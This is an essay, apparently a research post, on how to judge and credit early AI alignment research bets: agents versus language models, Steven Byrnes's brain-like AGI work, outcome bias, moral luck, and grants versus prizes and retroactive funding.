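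The review's list of the year's most valuable papers included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on interrupting RL agents, and three works of formal theory, one of them on logical induction. The review ended with seven neglected problems, such as reward hacking and how an AI should act when it is unsure what is right, but none was specifically about systems that learn from text.

### Was the field badly divided?

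The example gives a rough way to judge that gap. At the end of 2016, it was defensible to put the chance that reward-trained agents would lead at 50–80%, and the chance that text predictors would at 5–20%. Taking the middle of each range, agents were 5.2 times as likely to lead. If the work was equally valuable in either case, and its returns grew with the square root of the number of people doing it, the field should have had about 27 (5.2²) people on agents for every one on text predictors. The ends of the ranges give ratios from about 6 to 1 up to 256 to 1.

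If 30 people were preparing for agents and none for text predictors, moving one of them to text predictors would have raised the expected value of their work by about 2%. That figure probably overstates the loss from not moving anyone, because the language models of 2016 were hard to experiment on and some of the work on agents carried over. By mid-2018, based on the middle of the ranges, the best split was one person on text predictors for every five on agents. From then on, having nobody work on text predictors would have been a serious mistake.

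The evidence doesn't show that the field divided its effort badly between 2015 and 2017. Researchers worked on formal theory, RL agents and problems common to many systems, and funders said openly that they wanted variety. Deep learning got too little of the 2015 money, but OpenAI, DeepMind and the new center at Berkeley soon added to the work on modern machine learning. The records are thin, and a proper count of who worked on what could change this conclusion.

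### Steven Byrnes's bet

Most alignment researchers now work on language models, so someone preparing for another kind of AI, as Steven Byrnes is, is like the newcomer who joins B. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) attributes human intelligence mainly to a single large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he believes is "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (large language models). He has worked on the threat from this kind of AI since 2019, when he was blogging about AI safety as a hobby.

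The 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* gives two reasons for studying brain-like AI rather than language models. The "diplomatic" reason is that AGI, as the post defines it, doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows what form it will take. Different people should therefore prepare for different possibilities, and research on brain-like AI has far fewer resources than research on language models. The "undiplomatic" reason is a guess that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, though the post acknowledges that they haven't stopped so far.

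The diplomatic answer is much easier to defend. Suppose brain-like AI has a 10% chance of coming first and language models have 90%. Under the square-root rule, a field of 1,000 people should have about 12 working on brain-like AI, and even a 3% chance would justify one person. Language models have kept improving quickly since Byrnes made his guess, so the undiplomatic answer looks weaker than it did a year ago. Someone who rejects the undiplomatic answer completely can still think Byrnes has chosen a good topic.

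Byrnes's research also shows that work on the agents of the 2010s could regain some of its value. He expects brain-like AI to be a kind of RL agent that, at least for the purposes of alignment, has more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go than with language models. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, and *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* warns that a bad one would produce an AI with no concern for human welfare. Byrnes wants them to be able to find a good answer in the published literature. One of his two main plans is to work out how human social instincts such as compassion arise and build something similar into the reward. The other is to shape the AI's desires more directly. He thinks both plans have severe problems.

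*My research agenda and work* makes the opposite bet, that the most likely route to AI that could take control of the future is language models with added systems for continuous learning and for managing their own actions. But it allows that Byrnes's kind of AI could overtake them.

Even if brain-like AI has a reasonable chance, Byrnes's choice could be a mistake if the research does harm. The square-root example assumed that research on a losing approach is at worst useless, but Byrnes says that practically everyone in the field thinks many of their colleagues' projects would make matters worse if they succeeded. If studying the brain's learning algorithm helps someone build it sooner, that harm could outweigh the benefit.

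Timing also matters. If language models become good enough to do alignment research, they might do much of Byrnes's work later and faster, which would be a reason to delay it. But the same models could also help someone discover the brain's algorithm, and then there might be very little time between the first working version and a dangerous one. Byrnes expects AI to go from weak to superhuman very quickly, and if he is right, his work has to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

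## When does a failed bet show that the choice was bad?

Most of a field's bets will fail even if it spreads them sensibly, so one failure can't prove that a researcher chose badly. But people with good judgement should do better in the long run than people without it. Results are therefore some evidence about judgement, though it's hard to work out how much.

### When the judge knows less than the chooser

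Baron and Hershey found that people rate a physician's decision lower when bad luck leads to a bad outcome, and Aiyer and colleagues found the same with a much larger group. But Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were sometimes relevant. They distinguished between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows afterwards, and what both know. Participants in their experiments had all the information the physician had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the patient's death.

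Outside a laboratory, the judge usually knows less than the decision-maker did. Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to start by suspecting a bad decision if a space shuttle explodes and we don't know why the people in charge let it fly. They consider outcomes most useful when the judge has little else to go on, especially if the decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew.

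Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, applied this standard to other researchers' experiments. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron argued that such experiments had failed to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone commits this fallacy if they know that rain makes streets wet, see a wet street, and conclude that it must have rained, although a burst pipe could have had the same effect. It would be equally wrong to conclude from a failure that the decision must have been bad. Still, seeing a wet street makes it more likely that it rained, and a failure can likewise make it more likely that the decision was bad.

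In alignment research, failure should count more heavily against a choice when the reasoning behind it was private. MIRI published its case for formal agent theory in detail, so critics can examine the argument and learn little more from the result. But MIRI kept the details of its 2017 projects secret. Outsiders judging the choice to pursue them have little evidence except that the projects didn't work, so it's fair to count that failure against the choice.

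Baron and Hershey mention learning for next time as another proper use of outcomes. If nobody knows the mix of cards in a deck, drawing a red card is a reason to expect more reds from the same deck. Similarly, the success of language models should make a funder today take simple, scaled-up methods more seriously, but it couldn't have helped anyone choose a topic in 2014.

### How much should one failure count?

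Suppose that researchers who are good at choosing topics succeed 30% of the time, and those who are bad at it succeed 10% of the time. In a group with 100 of each, 70 good choosers and 90 bad ones will fail. If we know only that a researcher failed, the chance that they are a good chooser is 70/160, or about 44%, which is only slightly below the 50% we started with. A success is much stronger evidence. Thirty good choosers and ten bad ones will succeed, so the chance rises to 30/40, or 75%.

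The percentages are invented, but the lopsided result is typical of fields where most projects fail. Both kinds of researcher usually fail, so a failure is only weak evidence of which kind someone is.

Suppose a researcher wrote ten papers about agents in simulated worlds, all of which would be useful only if such agents became the leading kind of AI. They didn't, so all ten papers failed. Because the papers all depended on one forecast, they count as one failure, and the chance that the researcher is a good chooser is still about 44%. If the papers had rested on three unrelated forecasts, and all three had failed, the chance would be 32%. A critic who treats the papers as ten separate failures will multiply the odds by 0.7/0.9 ten times and wrongly conclude that the chance is only about 7%.

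If twenty researchers chose to study agents because AlphaGo had impressed them all, their failed bets aren't twenty independent signs of bad judgement. Likewise, someone who wrote ten papers on language models in 2019 shouldn't get credit for ten correct forecasts.

The calculation also assumes that good choosers succeed more often, which isn't always true. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, compare a lottery that has a 60% chance of paying $10 with one that has a 20% chance of paying $100. The first pays $6 on average and the second $20, so anyone who isn't very averse to risk should choose the second, although it usually pays nothing. Suppose we think someone is equally likely to have chosen either lottery, and then learn that they won nothing. The chance that they chose the better lottery rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, so the failure should improve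 our opinion of their choice.

MIRI's supporters saw formal agent theory as a bet with a small chance of a very large benefit. They may have overestimated the chance or the benefit, but the theory's lack of success so far can't show that they did. A funder who ranked researchers by how often they succeeded would push them towards topics with a high chance of a small benefit.

### Comparing people who had the same information

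Friedman and Zeckhauser study foreign policy, where people keep arguing about what a rational leader would have done. They propose the narrower question of whether the leader predicted the results better or worse than other people with similar information. They call this ability "relative foresight". Judging it doesn't require deciding how predictable an event was, because everyone in the comparison faced the same difficulty.

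The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that he was there at 95%, the agency's deputy director said 60%, and a team assigned to be sceptical said about 40%. The average estimate was 69%. Obama said the odds were fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's score was (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, while someone who gave the average would have scored about 0.10.

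The raid that killed Osama bin Laden was one of Obama's most celebrated successes, yet his forecast about it was worse than most of his advisers'. Most people now consider his 2009 decision to send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan a failure, but he had been more doubtful than his generals that it would work. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat the raid as evidence against his foresight and the troop increase as evidence for it. They also warn that one or two cases can't separate skill from luck.

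Almost nobody in 2016 thought text predictors were likely to become the leading approach to AI, so early alignment researchers who failed to foresee their success did no worse in this respect than other well-informed people.

It also gives some people credit, including Paul Christiano for his 2016 case for known methods and Jan Leike for his 2019 forecast that advanced AI was about six years away. In *What just happened*, Ngo writes that Leike and Dario Amodei were right that progress would be faster than nearly everyone thought, but wrong about the date, since they expected AGI to exist by now. If it arrives in 2030, Leike's forecast of about 2025 would be off by five years, while a colleague's forecast of 2060 would be off by thirty. Leike would deserve credit for the better forecast even though AGI arrived later than he predicted.

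Relative foresight measures only the quality of forecasts, and a choice depends on more than a forecast. Obama ordered the raid despite his doubts, and someone who correctly predicts what kind of AI will be built can still choose a useless project.

### The opposite mistake

Someone who takes all this seriously may start to excuse every failure, because any failed project can look reasonable if its defenders can choose which facts to stress and which futures to imagine.

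The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades, and published the results in 2005. He also asked many of the experts afterwards about their mistakes. Those who had been wrong agreed more strongly with a set of excuses for failed forecasts than those who had been right. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two of these excuses, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will still happen later.

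Vague forecasts make excuses easier. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. A forecaster who says that something might happen can claim to have meant 90% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Either way, the Brier score would be 0.01, which is almost perfect.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock said that American liberals in the 1980s feared President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the country could be contained but would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's radical reforms, yet almost everyone felt vindicated afterwards. Conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

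Defenders of early alignment research can say that agents trained from scratch nearly won, citing AlphaZero and *Dota*, or that the work on agents was merely early, because RL has become important again. Either claim may be true, but the best defence of the choice is that the evidence available in 2016 favoured agents. People who say their failed bets were nearly right should also admit when their successful bets nearly failed, which the experts Tetlock studied seldom did. By his own account, Amodei thought in 2019 that scaling had only an even chance of working, so his success was partly luck.

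Ngo argues in *What just happened* that alignment researchers are especially prone to this kind of rationalisation. They often justify a project by the difference it will make to the future of AI, and the future could go so many ways that almost any project looks valuable in some of them. They can justify past work in the same way. Someone whose work sped up AI can always describe how things could have gone worse without it.

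Ngo's main example is the overhang argument, which holds that if developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, they may later catch up in a sudden and dangerous jump, so steady progress now is safer. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up. Supporters can also defend it against any evidence, because they can always imagine an alternative worse than what happened.

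Ngo makes a similar complaint about researchers who said that language models were a safer route to AGI than RL. People at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic first made language models larger and then trained them by RL from human feedback, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. He allows that the argument may still have been good reasoning at the time. The evidence isn't as strong as he suggests, because someone could consistently think that a little RL on top of a language model was safer than an agent trained entirely by reward. An argument can also be correct even if people adopt it for selfish reasons.

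Refusing to consider what might have happened would also be unfair to people who chose not to publish. A researcher who replied to Ngo described a retreat in early 2023 where a group discussed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of this and kept working on theory. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

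People can also misremember what they used to believe. In an online discussion after GPT-4 came out, one participant said that people now often forget or play down assumptions that were common in alignment discussions in 2019. They gave the example of a 2019 post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that might break things because nobody had told them not to. The participant expected that if someone built a robot that cleaned a room without breaking anything, many people would say they had never considered this the hard part.

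Others in the discussion replied that some people had said so at the time. One quoted an old comment warning that a method might work for cleaning robots but fail for a superintelligence. Another quoted MIRI's view that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Researchers evidently disagreed all along, so neither critics nor defenders can fairly attribute one view to the whole field.

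Quoting what particular people wrote is a better method. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a 2016 paper by Nate Soares, who wrote that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task", and compares this claim with what GPT-4 can do. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle whether he was wrong. GPT-4 can describe what people want very well, but Soares could reply that the hard part is extracting preferences safely.

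### Tests that don't depend on the outcome

A critic can learn more from how people made a choice than from how it turned out. Suppose poor choosers ignore a strong objection 60% of the time, and good choosers do so 20% of the time. The failure of a researcher's bet had lowered the chance that the researcher was a good chooser from 50% to 44%. Learning that the researcher had also ignored a strong objection would lower it to 21%.

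How someone made a choice isn't conclusive evidence of whether the choice was good. Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, attacked Israel in 1973 although most of his military advisers thought an attack could not force concessions. He removed a war minister who refused to plan it. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that Sadat often trusted his instincts over careful deliberation, yet he predicted the results of this war better than his advisers did. Good procedure is still a useful sign of a good choice, especially when nobody can measure the quality of the choice directly.

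If no informed person objected to a bet at the time, the mistake probably wasn't obvious. One example is the charge that alignment researchers should have been studying language models by 2016. The idea was available, since one researcher in the discussion about 2019 cites a 2015 post as evidence of having expected agents built from language models to work well. But the charge is weak for 2016 because it's hard to find anyone who told colleagues that year that they were neglecting text predictors. It becomes much stronger after GPT-1 appeared in June 2018.

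**Did the researchers answer it?** The answer needn't have been correct, but it should have been one that a well-informed opponent had to take seriously. Critics told MIRI that its theory would be of little use to people who built AI by training neural networks. Soares replied publicly in 2015 and 2016. He had a serious answer to the complaint that real systems use rough methods, but he left the most damaging objection largely unanswered, which was how such a small group could persuade the rest of the field to build AI differently.

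Whether a failed bet was a bad choice depends partly on whether the researchers had a better option. The gridworlds would have taught researchers more if the agents had received human feedback. But Leike, who led the gridworlds work, was also a main contributor to the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. He took the better option that same year and also built some test worlds that took little work to build. Doing both is easier to defend than building the gridworlds alone. Other researchers might not have had the better option. A mathematician with no experience of training neural networks, for example, couldn't simply have joined the 2017 project.

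**Did they change course when the evidence came?** DeepMind is a useful comparison because it had strong commercial reasons to notice what was working. Ngo recalls that one of its teams was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent much as animals had, partly by hunting and eating each other. As far as he knows, nothing came of it. The company's leaders paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, thought language was of limited value without experience of the real world. Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI, argued that language already contains the knowledge of people who have had that experience. In 2020, about two years after GPT-1, he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

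Some alignment researchers moved faster than that. One who joined the field in late 2017 had expected that deep learning wouldn't lead to AGI, because networks seemed bad at handling unfamiliar situations. The success of OpenAI's *Dota* agents in June 2018 surprised this researcher extremely. They were still sceptical that December, but had largely changed their mind by the middle of 2019. Others changed only part of their approach. In 2019 Leike, Ngo and Miljan Martic were working with language, but still in a simulated world, where they taught characters to follow written instructions. None of these researchers was unusually slow by the standards of the time. Someone who ignored language models until ChatGPT would be much harder to defend.

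**Did they write down what would change their minds?** Ngo wants people to name the beliefs their decisions depend on, then admit when events disprove those beliefs or say publicly that their reasons have changed. He thinks this works better for individuals than for groups, where no particular person has to answer for a statement. It is hard to do, even in his own example, which is that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity. Readers could check whether he sticks to that standard, but it's difficult to imagine an event that would disprove it.

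Few people in early alignment research passed this test. MIRI's claim that its solutions would help with AI systems of any design is hard to check, because no particular system could disprove it. One critic has complained that words such as "deconfusion" help protect theories from being proved wrong. Among the exceptions was a researcher who, in the autumn of 2018, wrote down a 7.5% chance that by 2028 transformative AI would come from RL over short tasks, judged by people or by other easily obtained measures. The researcher gave another 7.5% chance that such methods would produce smart enough models by then, but that practical engineering would delay their effects by five to ten years. The researcher now admits to overestimating RL's role. Because these estimates were written down at the time, readers can compare them with what happened.

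Soares also deserves some credit for making specific predictions. He predicted how reviewers would receive MIRI's papers, and in 2015 he said he would be surprised if advanced AI turned out to be just a big neural network trained for a long time. The second prediction was wrong, and we know that because it was so specific. A critic who now says that MIRI's approach was obviously doomed should be able to point to an equally specific prediction from the same period. Most of today's critics can't, though Jacob, a commenter who argued with Soares in 2015, can.

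## What credit is due to research that another architecture would have made useful?

A researcher can choose a topic well, answer the critics, change course in time and still produce something that nobody uses. Cooperative inverse RL, for example, would have suited robots that plan with explicit beliefs about what people want, but developers built language models. Its defenders can argue that it would have mattered if AI had developed differently. Anyone who awards jobs, grants or praise has to decide how much credit to give for that.

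### Three rules for giving credit

Credit by use depends only on the good that research did. Credit by expected value depends on the good it could be expected to do when the researcher chose it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Credit for learning depends on what the research taught other people, including which approaches don't work.

Suppose project A prepares for an approach with a 20% chance of leading to advanced AI, and would be worth 100 if the approach succeeded. Project B prepares for an approach with a 60% chance and would be worth 25. Each project is worth nothing if its approach doesn't lead to advanced AI, and B's approach turns out to be the one that does.

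| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit by use | 0 | 25 |
| Credit by expected value | 20 | 15 |
| Credit by expected value, if A had a 30% chance of finishing in time | 6 | 15 |

B gets all the credit if we judge by use, but A had the higher expected value if its team was certain to produce something that worked. If the team had only a 30% chance of that, A's expected value falls to 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. The chance would have to be above 75% for A to beat B's 15. B's value should be discounted in the same way. If B's team began with only an even chance of producing something that worked, its expected value was 7.5, not 15.

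The claim that A "would have mattered" therefore depends on both A's approach winning and A's work succeeding. We know that the approach lost, but we may never learn whether the work would have succeeded, because nobody built the system it was for. Even if A's approach had won, the work would have been worth 30 on average, not 100. For example, even if machines had reasoned explicitly, someone would still have had to turn the theory of logical induction into something practical.

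Thomas Edison famously defended credit for learning. According to the online magazine Slate, an associate thought Edison must be disappointed to have no results. Edison replied that he had plenty, because he knew "several thousand things that won't work".

Knowing that something doesn't work is valuable only if somebody would otherwise have tried it. If three groups would each have spent a year on a method but decide not to after reading about a failure, publishing that failure saves three years of work. Publishing a second failure of the same kind saves almost nothing. An unpublished failure helps only the group that had it, so the projects MIRI began in 2017 and kept private earn little credit of this kind.

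Research designed for an architecture that lost out to another may not earn much credit. The other architecture's success doesn't show whether the research's method works, so a team that tested its method on a real system and saw it fail has probably taught others more. But the research might leave behind a proof, or a set of tests that others can adapt, as researchers have adapted the AI safety gridworlds for language models.

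### Insurance that nobody claimed

A's defenders could compare it to fire insurance. A family that insures its house for thirty years and never has a fire hasn't made a mistake, because it was protected while a fire was possible. A field can likewise be right to prepare for an unlikely approach.

But an insurance company has a legal duty to pay, while a project with a 30% chance of working is more like a policy from a company that pays three claims in ten. Such a policy may still be worth buying, but at a much lower price. Insurers can also estimate how often fires happen from records of thousands of houses, and nobody had such records for approaches to AI.

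The comparison with fire insurance also understates the loss. A family whose house doesn't burn down has lost only its premiums, but alignment researchers still had a problem to solve after A's approach lost out, because advanced AI was coming by another route. A was more like flood insurance on a house that later caught fire. The family may have been right to buy it, but it doesn't cover the fire damage.

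Research has one advantage over an insurance policy, which is worth nothing once it expires. Research can still turn out to be useful for something else, as learning from human comparisons did.

### Can praise depend on luck?

Philosophers discuss this question under the name "moral luck". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as a case in which we correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge them for depended on things outside their control. Immanuel Kant thought that luck should make no difference, and wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel.

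Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, argues that our actual moral judgements depend partly on outcomes. We see a moral difference between rescuing someone from a burning building and dropping them from a twelfth-storey window during the attempt. His example of the Decembrists, who persuaded Russian troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825, is closer to a research bet. They would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, Nagel thinks they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them. We can judge such a decision in advance by what people could have known, but he thinks a further judgement has to wait for the outcome, because the outcome determines what they have done. Nagel is also drawn to Kant's view that outcomes should not affect moral judgement, and believes nobody has a satisfactory way to reconcile the two.

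Bernard Williams, who started the modern debate alongside Nagel in 1976, imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to become a great artist in Tahiti. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, explains that Williams separated two ways this Gauguin could fail. If he is shipwrecked on the way, he has no justification for leaving, but nothing has shown that he was wrong, because his talent was never tested. If he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, he was wrong about himself, and his choice is unjustified.

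This distinction is useful for judging research. People who invent a method that doesn't work are like the Gauguin who paints badly, while those who prepared for an approach that lost because of what other people built are more like the Gauguin in the shipwreck. Someone who studied RL agents in 2016 had almost no influence over whether OpenAI would train GPT-1, so for them the rise of language models was bad luck from outside. MIRI's case is less clear because it hoped to change how people built AI, so the success of neural networks was partly a failure of its own plan. *Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* argues that a failure with causes inside the project isn't simply bad luck, and that only luck from outside can remove responsibility. If so, bad luck excuses MIRI for only part of what happened.

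Critics of Williams deny that we ever have to know the result of a choice to tell whether it was justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* says that whether Gauguin chose rationally depends on what he knew when he left, such as whether he had shown any talent and whether his family was really holding him back. Later success might help him defend his choice in an argument, but it can't change how good the choice was.

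The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Enoch's example of a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her decision by the odds she had, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch adds that how well she played those odds is a better guide to her future decisions than the result of one shot. A funder choosing whom to support next should likewise care about how well researchers played the odds they had.

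Michael Zimmerman keeps what is right on both sides by distinguishing how many things a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. If two men carry out identical plans to harm someone and one fails by chance, only the other is responsible for an injury, but Zimmerman thinks both are equally to blame. By the same reasoning, B's team is responsible for a method that people use and A's team is not, and luck can properly affect praise for that result. Both teams may still deserve equal praise for their judgement and skill, because luck shouldn't affect praise for a choice.

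Zimmerman takes the idea further, holding that people are also responsible for what they would freely have done in other circumstances. Applied to research, this view would give credit to a logician who had never heard of alignment but would have done brilliant work on it. A funder could not give credit that widely, because nobody could find all such people. A's team, however, did its work, and others can read it.

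The encyclopedia describes studies by Kneer and Machery in which people who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case assigned more blame when the harm was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. The studies concerned blame for harm, not praise for research, but they suggest we could judge a failed project more fairly by comparing it with a successful one that began with similar evidence.

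### Why not reward good intentions?

Adam Smith discussed the problem two centuries before Nagel and Williams, in *Of the Influence of Fortune upon the Sentiments of Mankind*, a section of his 1759 book. He thought everyone agrees that only intentions deserve praise or blame, but that hardly anyone's feelings follow this rule. One of his examples is an architect whose plans nobody carries out. Good judges can see all of the architect's genius in the plans, but they never admire the plans as they would a magnificent building.

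Smith thought this inconsistency was useful, because people who could win full praise just for meaning well would have less reason to act. He thought we could fairly say "We esteem you, and love you; but we owe you nothing" to someone of the noblest feelings who asked for a high reward but had never had the chance to be of service.

A's team has a stronger claim to credit than that person, because it did the work, but a weaker claim than the architect. Experts can tell from a building plan whether the roof will stay up. They couldn't judge a theory of advanced AI nearly as confidently, so the theory alone proved less.

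Rewarding expected value also tempts teams to exaggerate. If A's team says its approach has a 40% chance of success instead of 20%, its credit doubles, and a single failure won't prove the figure wrong. A team that already has its money may also stop trying, or do what it would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy worried about this when it reviewed the 2015 grants.

Paying only for use has a different problem. Suppose each team's pay equals the value of what people use. A's team can then expect 20 on average and B's team 15 (ignoring the risk that either fails to finish), so researchers who care only about average income should choose A. But few people can live on a one-in-five chance of a large income. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of their pay, A offers 0.2 × √100 = 2 and B offers 0.6 × √25 = 3, so they will choose B. B is even more attractive if every success earns the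 same reward, such as a permanent job, because only the chance of success matters. People might still spread out across approaches if they had to share a fixed prize with everyone else on the winning one, as Kitcher's fame-seeking chemists did. Companies that keep hiring for the favoured approach remove that incentive to spread out.

The economist Gustavo Manso found in a theoretical model that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for this effect among American biologists by comparing scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The Hughes Institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, while the NIH funds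 specific projects and is less forgiving when they fail.

The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before their appointment. We'd expect people who take more risks to have both more flops and more big successes. But the Hughes institute chose its scientists for their promise, and the team could only partly rule out other explanations, such as extra money.

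The Hughes scientists still had to answer for their work. At the first review, which was fairly lax, reviewers mainly checked that they had started risky new projects. The second depended much more on performance. A review like the second would be harder to arrange in alignment. A's team could do excellent work for ten years and have nothing in use by then, so the reviewers would have to judge the work itself.

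### Grants, prizes and payment afterwards

A grant pays researchers before they do the work, and a prize pays them after they succeed. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), from an organisation that promotes prizes, argues that a prize minimises a funder's risk and leaves researchers to choose their own methods. But that risk passes to the researchers, who may work for years and get nothing.

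The slides for *Designing Scientific Grants* list conditions that favour grants, and two of them fitted early alignment research well: nobody can specify the desired result precisely in advance, and researchers need the money up front. Before logical induction, for instance, a funder could hardly have written the rules for a prize in logical uncertainty. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) also argues that grants are probably the most effective way to support early-stage work.

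Grants have also spread for worse reasons. *Prizes versus Grants*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a *New York Times* article which says that prizes were fairly common in the 1700s. Grants began to replace them partly because scientists came to need expensive equipment and staff before they could discover anything, but also because grants were easier for officials and for the scientists who received them.

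Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser point out that grants don't come with contractually enforceable goals, so researchers have a lot of freedom in how they use them. This can turn out very well. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and put almost all his effort into the third. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for techniques that grew out of the work. The same freedom would have let him waste the grant, and scientists who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to become famous examples.

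Retroactive funding also pays for finished work, but the funder doesn't have to announce a target first. In 2015 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried this with the Impact Purchase, which bought "certificates of impact", or shares in the good that somebody had already done. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), they argued that judging finished work takes less effort than predicting results and rewards people for performance rather than skill at raising money. They also noted that someone has to fund a project before there is anything to sell.

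The first round of the impact purchase attracted eight submissions. According to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the buyers paid $600 for half of a blog post about donation matching and $400 for 3% of the work of organising a series of parties, which valued the whole post at $1,200 and the organising at about $13,300. The buyers stressed that their evaluations were rough, so even finished work is hard to value. Two years later, in *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 in ordinary funding for independent researchers, at $10,000 a month while they worked.

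Investors could in principle fill the gap by paying researchers early in return for a share of any later reward. If they expected a funder to pay 100 for A once people used it, and A had a 6% chance of getting that far, they could pay up to 6 now. A's team would then receive its expected value in advance, although the funder paid only for use. But this depends on the funder paying the full 100 for a rare success. If investors expected only 25, they would offer no more than 1.5.

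A retroactive funder could also pay A's team for the expected value of its failed project. The funder would then have to estimate the odds as they stood in 2014 while knowing which architecture won, and hindsight bias would probably make A's 20% chance look more like 10%. Recording three estimates when the work begins would be safer: the chance that the architecture wins, the chance that the work succeeds if the architecture wins, and the value of that success.

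### Thanks for ambitious failures

This question came up on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Dan Braun, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious AI safety research that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. He thought jobs and funding discouraged such work. His thanks extended to research that many others might have seen at the time was going nowhere, but not to research that was likely to do harm. He praised the researchers' courage and thanked them for their "+EV" (positive expected value).

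Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that he wished Braun had thanked people for directions he was glad they had pursued, "at least ex ante". Shlegeris felt that way about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theory. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, had probably been pretty bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead.

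Shlegeris's standard is better for giving credit. A careful long shot and a project with obvious flaws would get the same praise under Braun's, but if a project really was obviously going nowhere, its expected value was low. Shlegeris was also right to count what people gave up, because A's 6 looks less respectable when compared with what the same team could have achieved on B.

Braun later explained that he had combined two groups: people who had given up money and recognition for research they thought valuable, whether or not it was ambitious, and people who had tried to solve fundamental problems. As an example of the money given up, he guessed that Steven Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. Braun said he had meant the post only as appreciation, and gratitude for a sacrifice doesn't depend on the expected value of the work. Such gratitude would be a mistake only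 if funders treated the sacrifice as a reason to pay for more of the same research.

Braun also listed formal agent theory among the ambitious work that he thought was, or had been, valuable in expectation. Someone replied that they weren't excited about encouraging more people to do it, but appreciated that people had tried it "back in the day". These views are consistent, because a topic that was a good choice in 2014 can be a poor one for a newcomer in 2026.

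They also disagreed about funding. Shlegeris doubted that it was biased against ambitious research. Someone at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees, though the funder didn't think this settled the matter. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's incoming leader still felt that the safety community undervalued its kind of research.

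Another participant thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, and that most of those people had strong opinions and preferred other directions. If so, it will be hard to assign credit fairly by expected value, because the people best able to estimate A's chances will often be working on B. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI had the same weakness.
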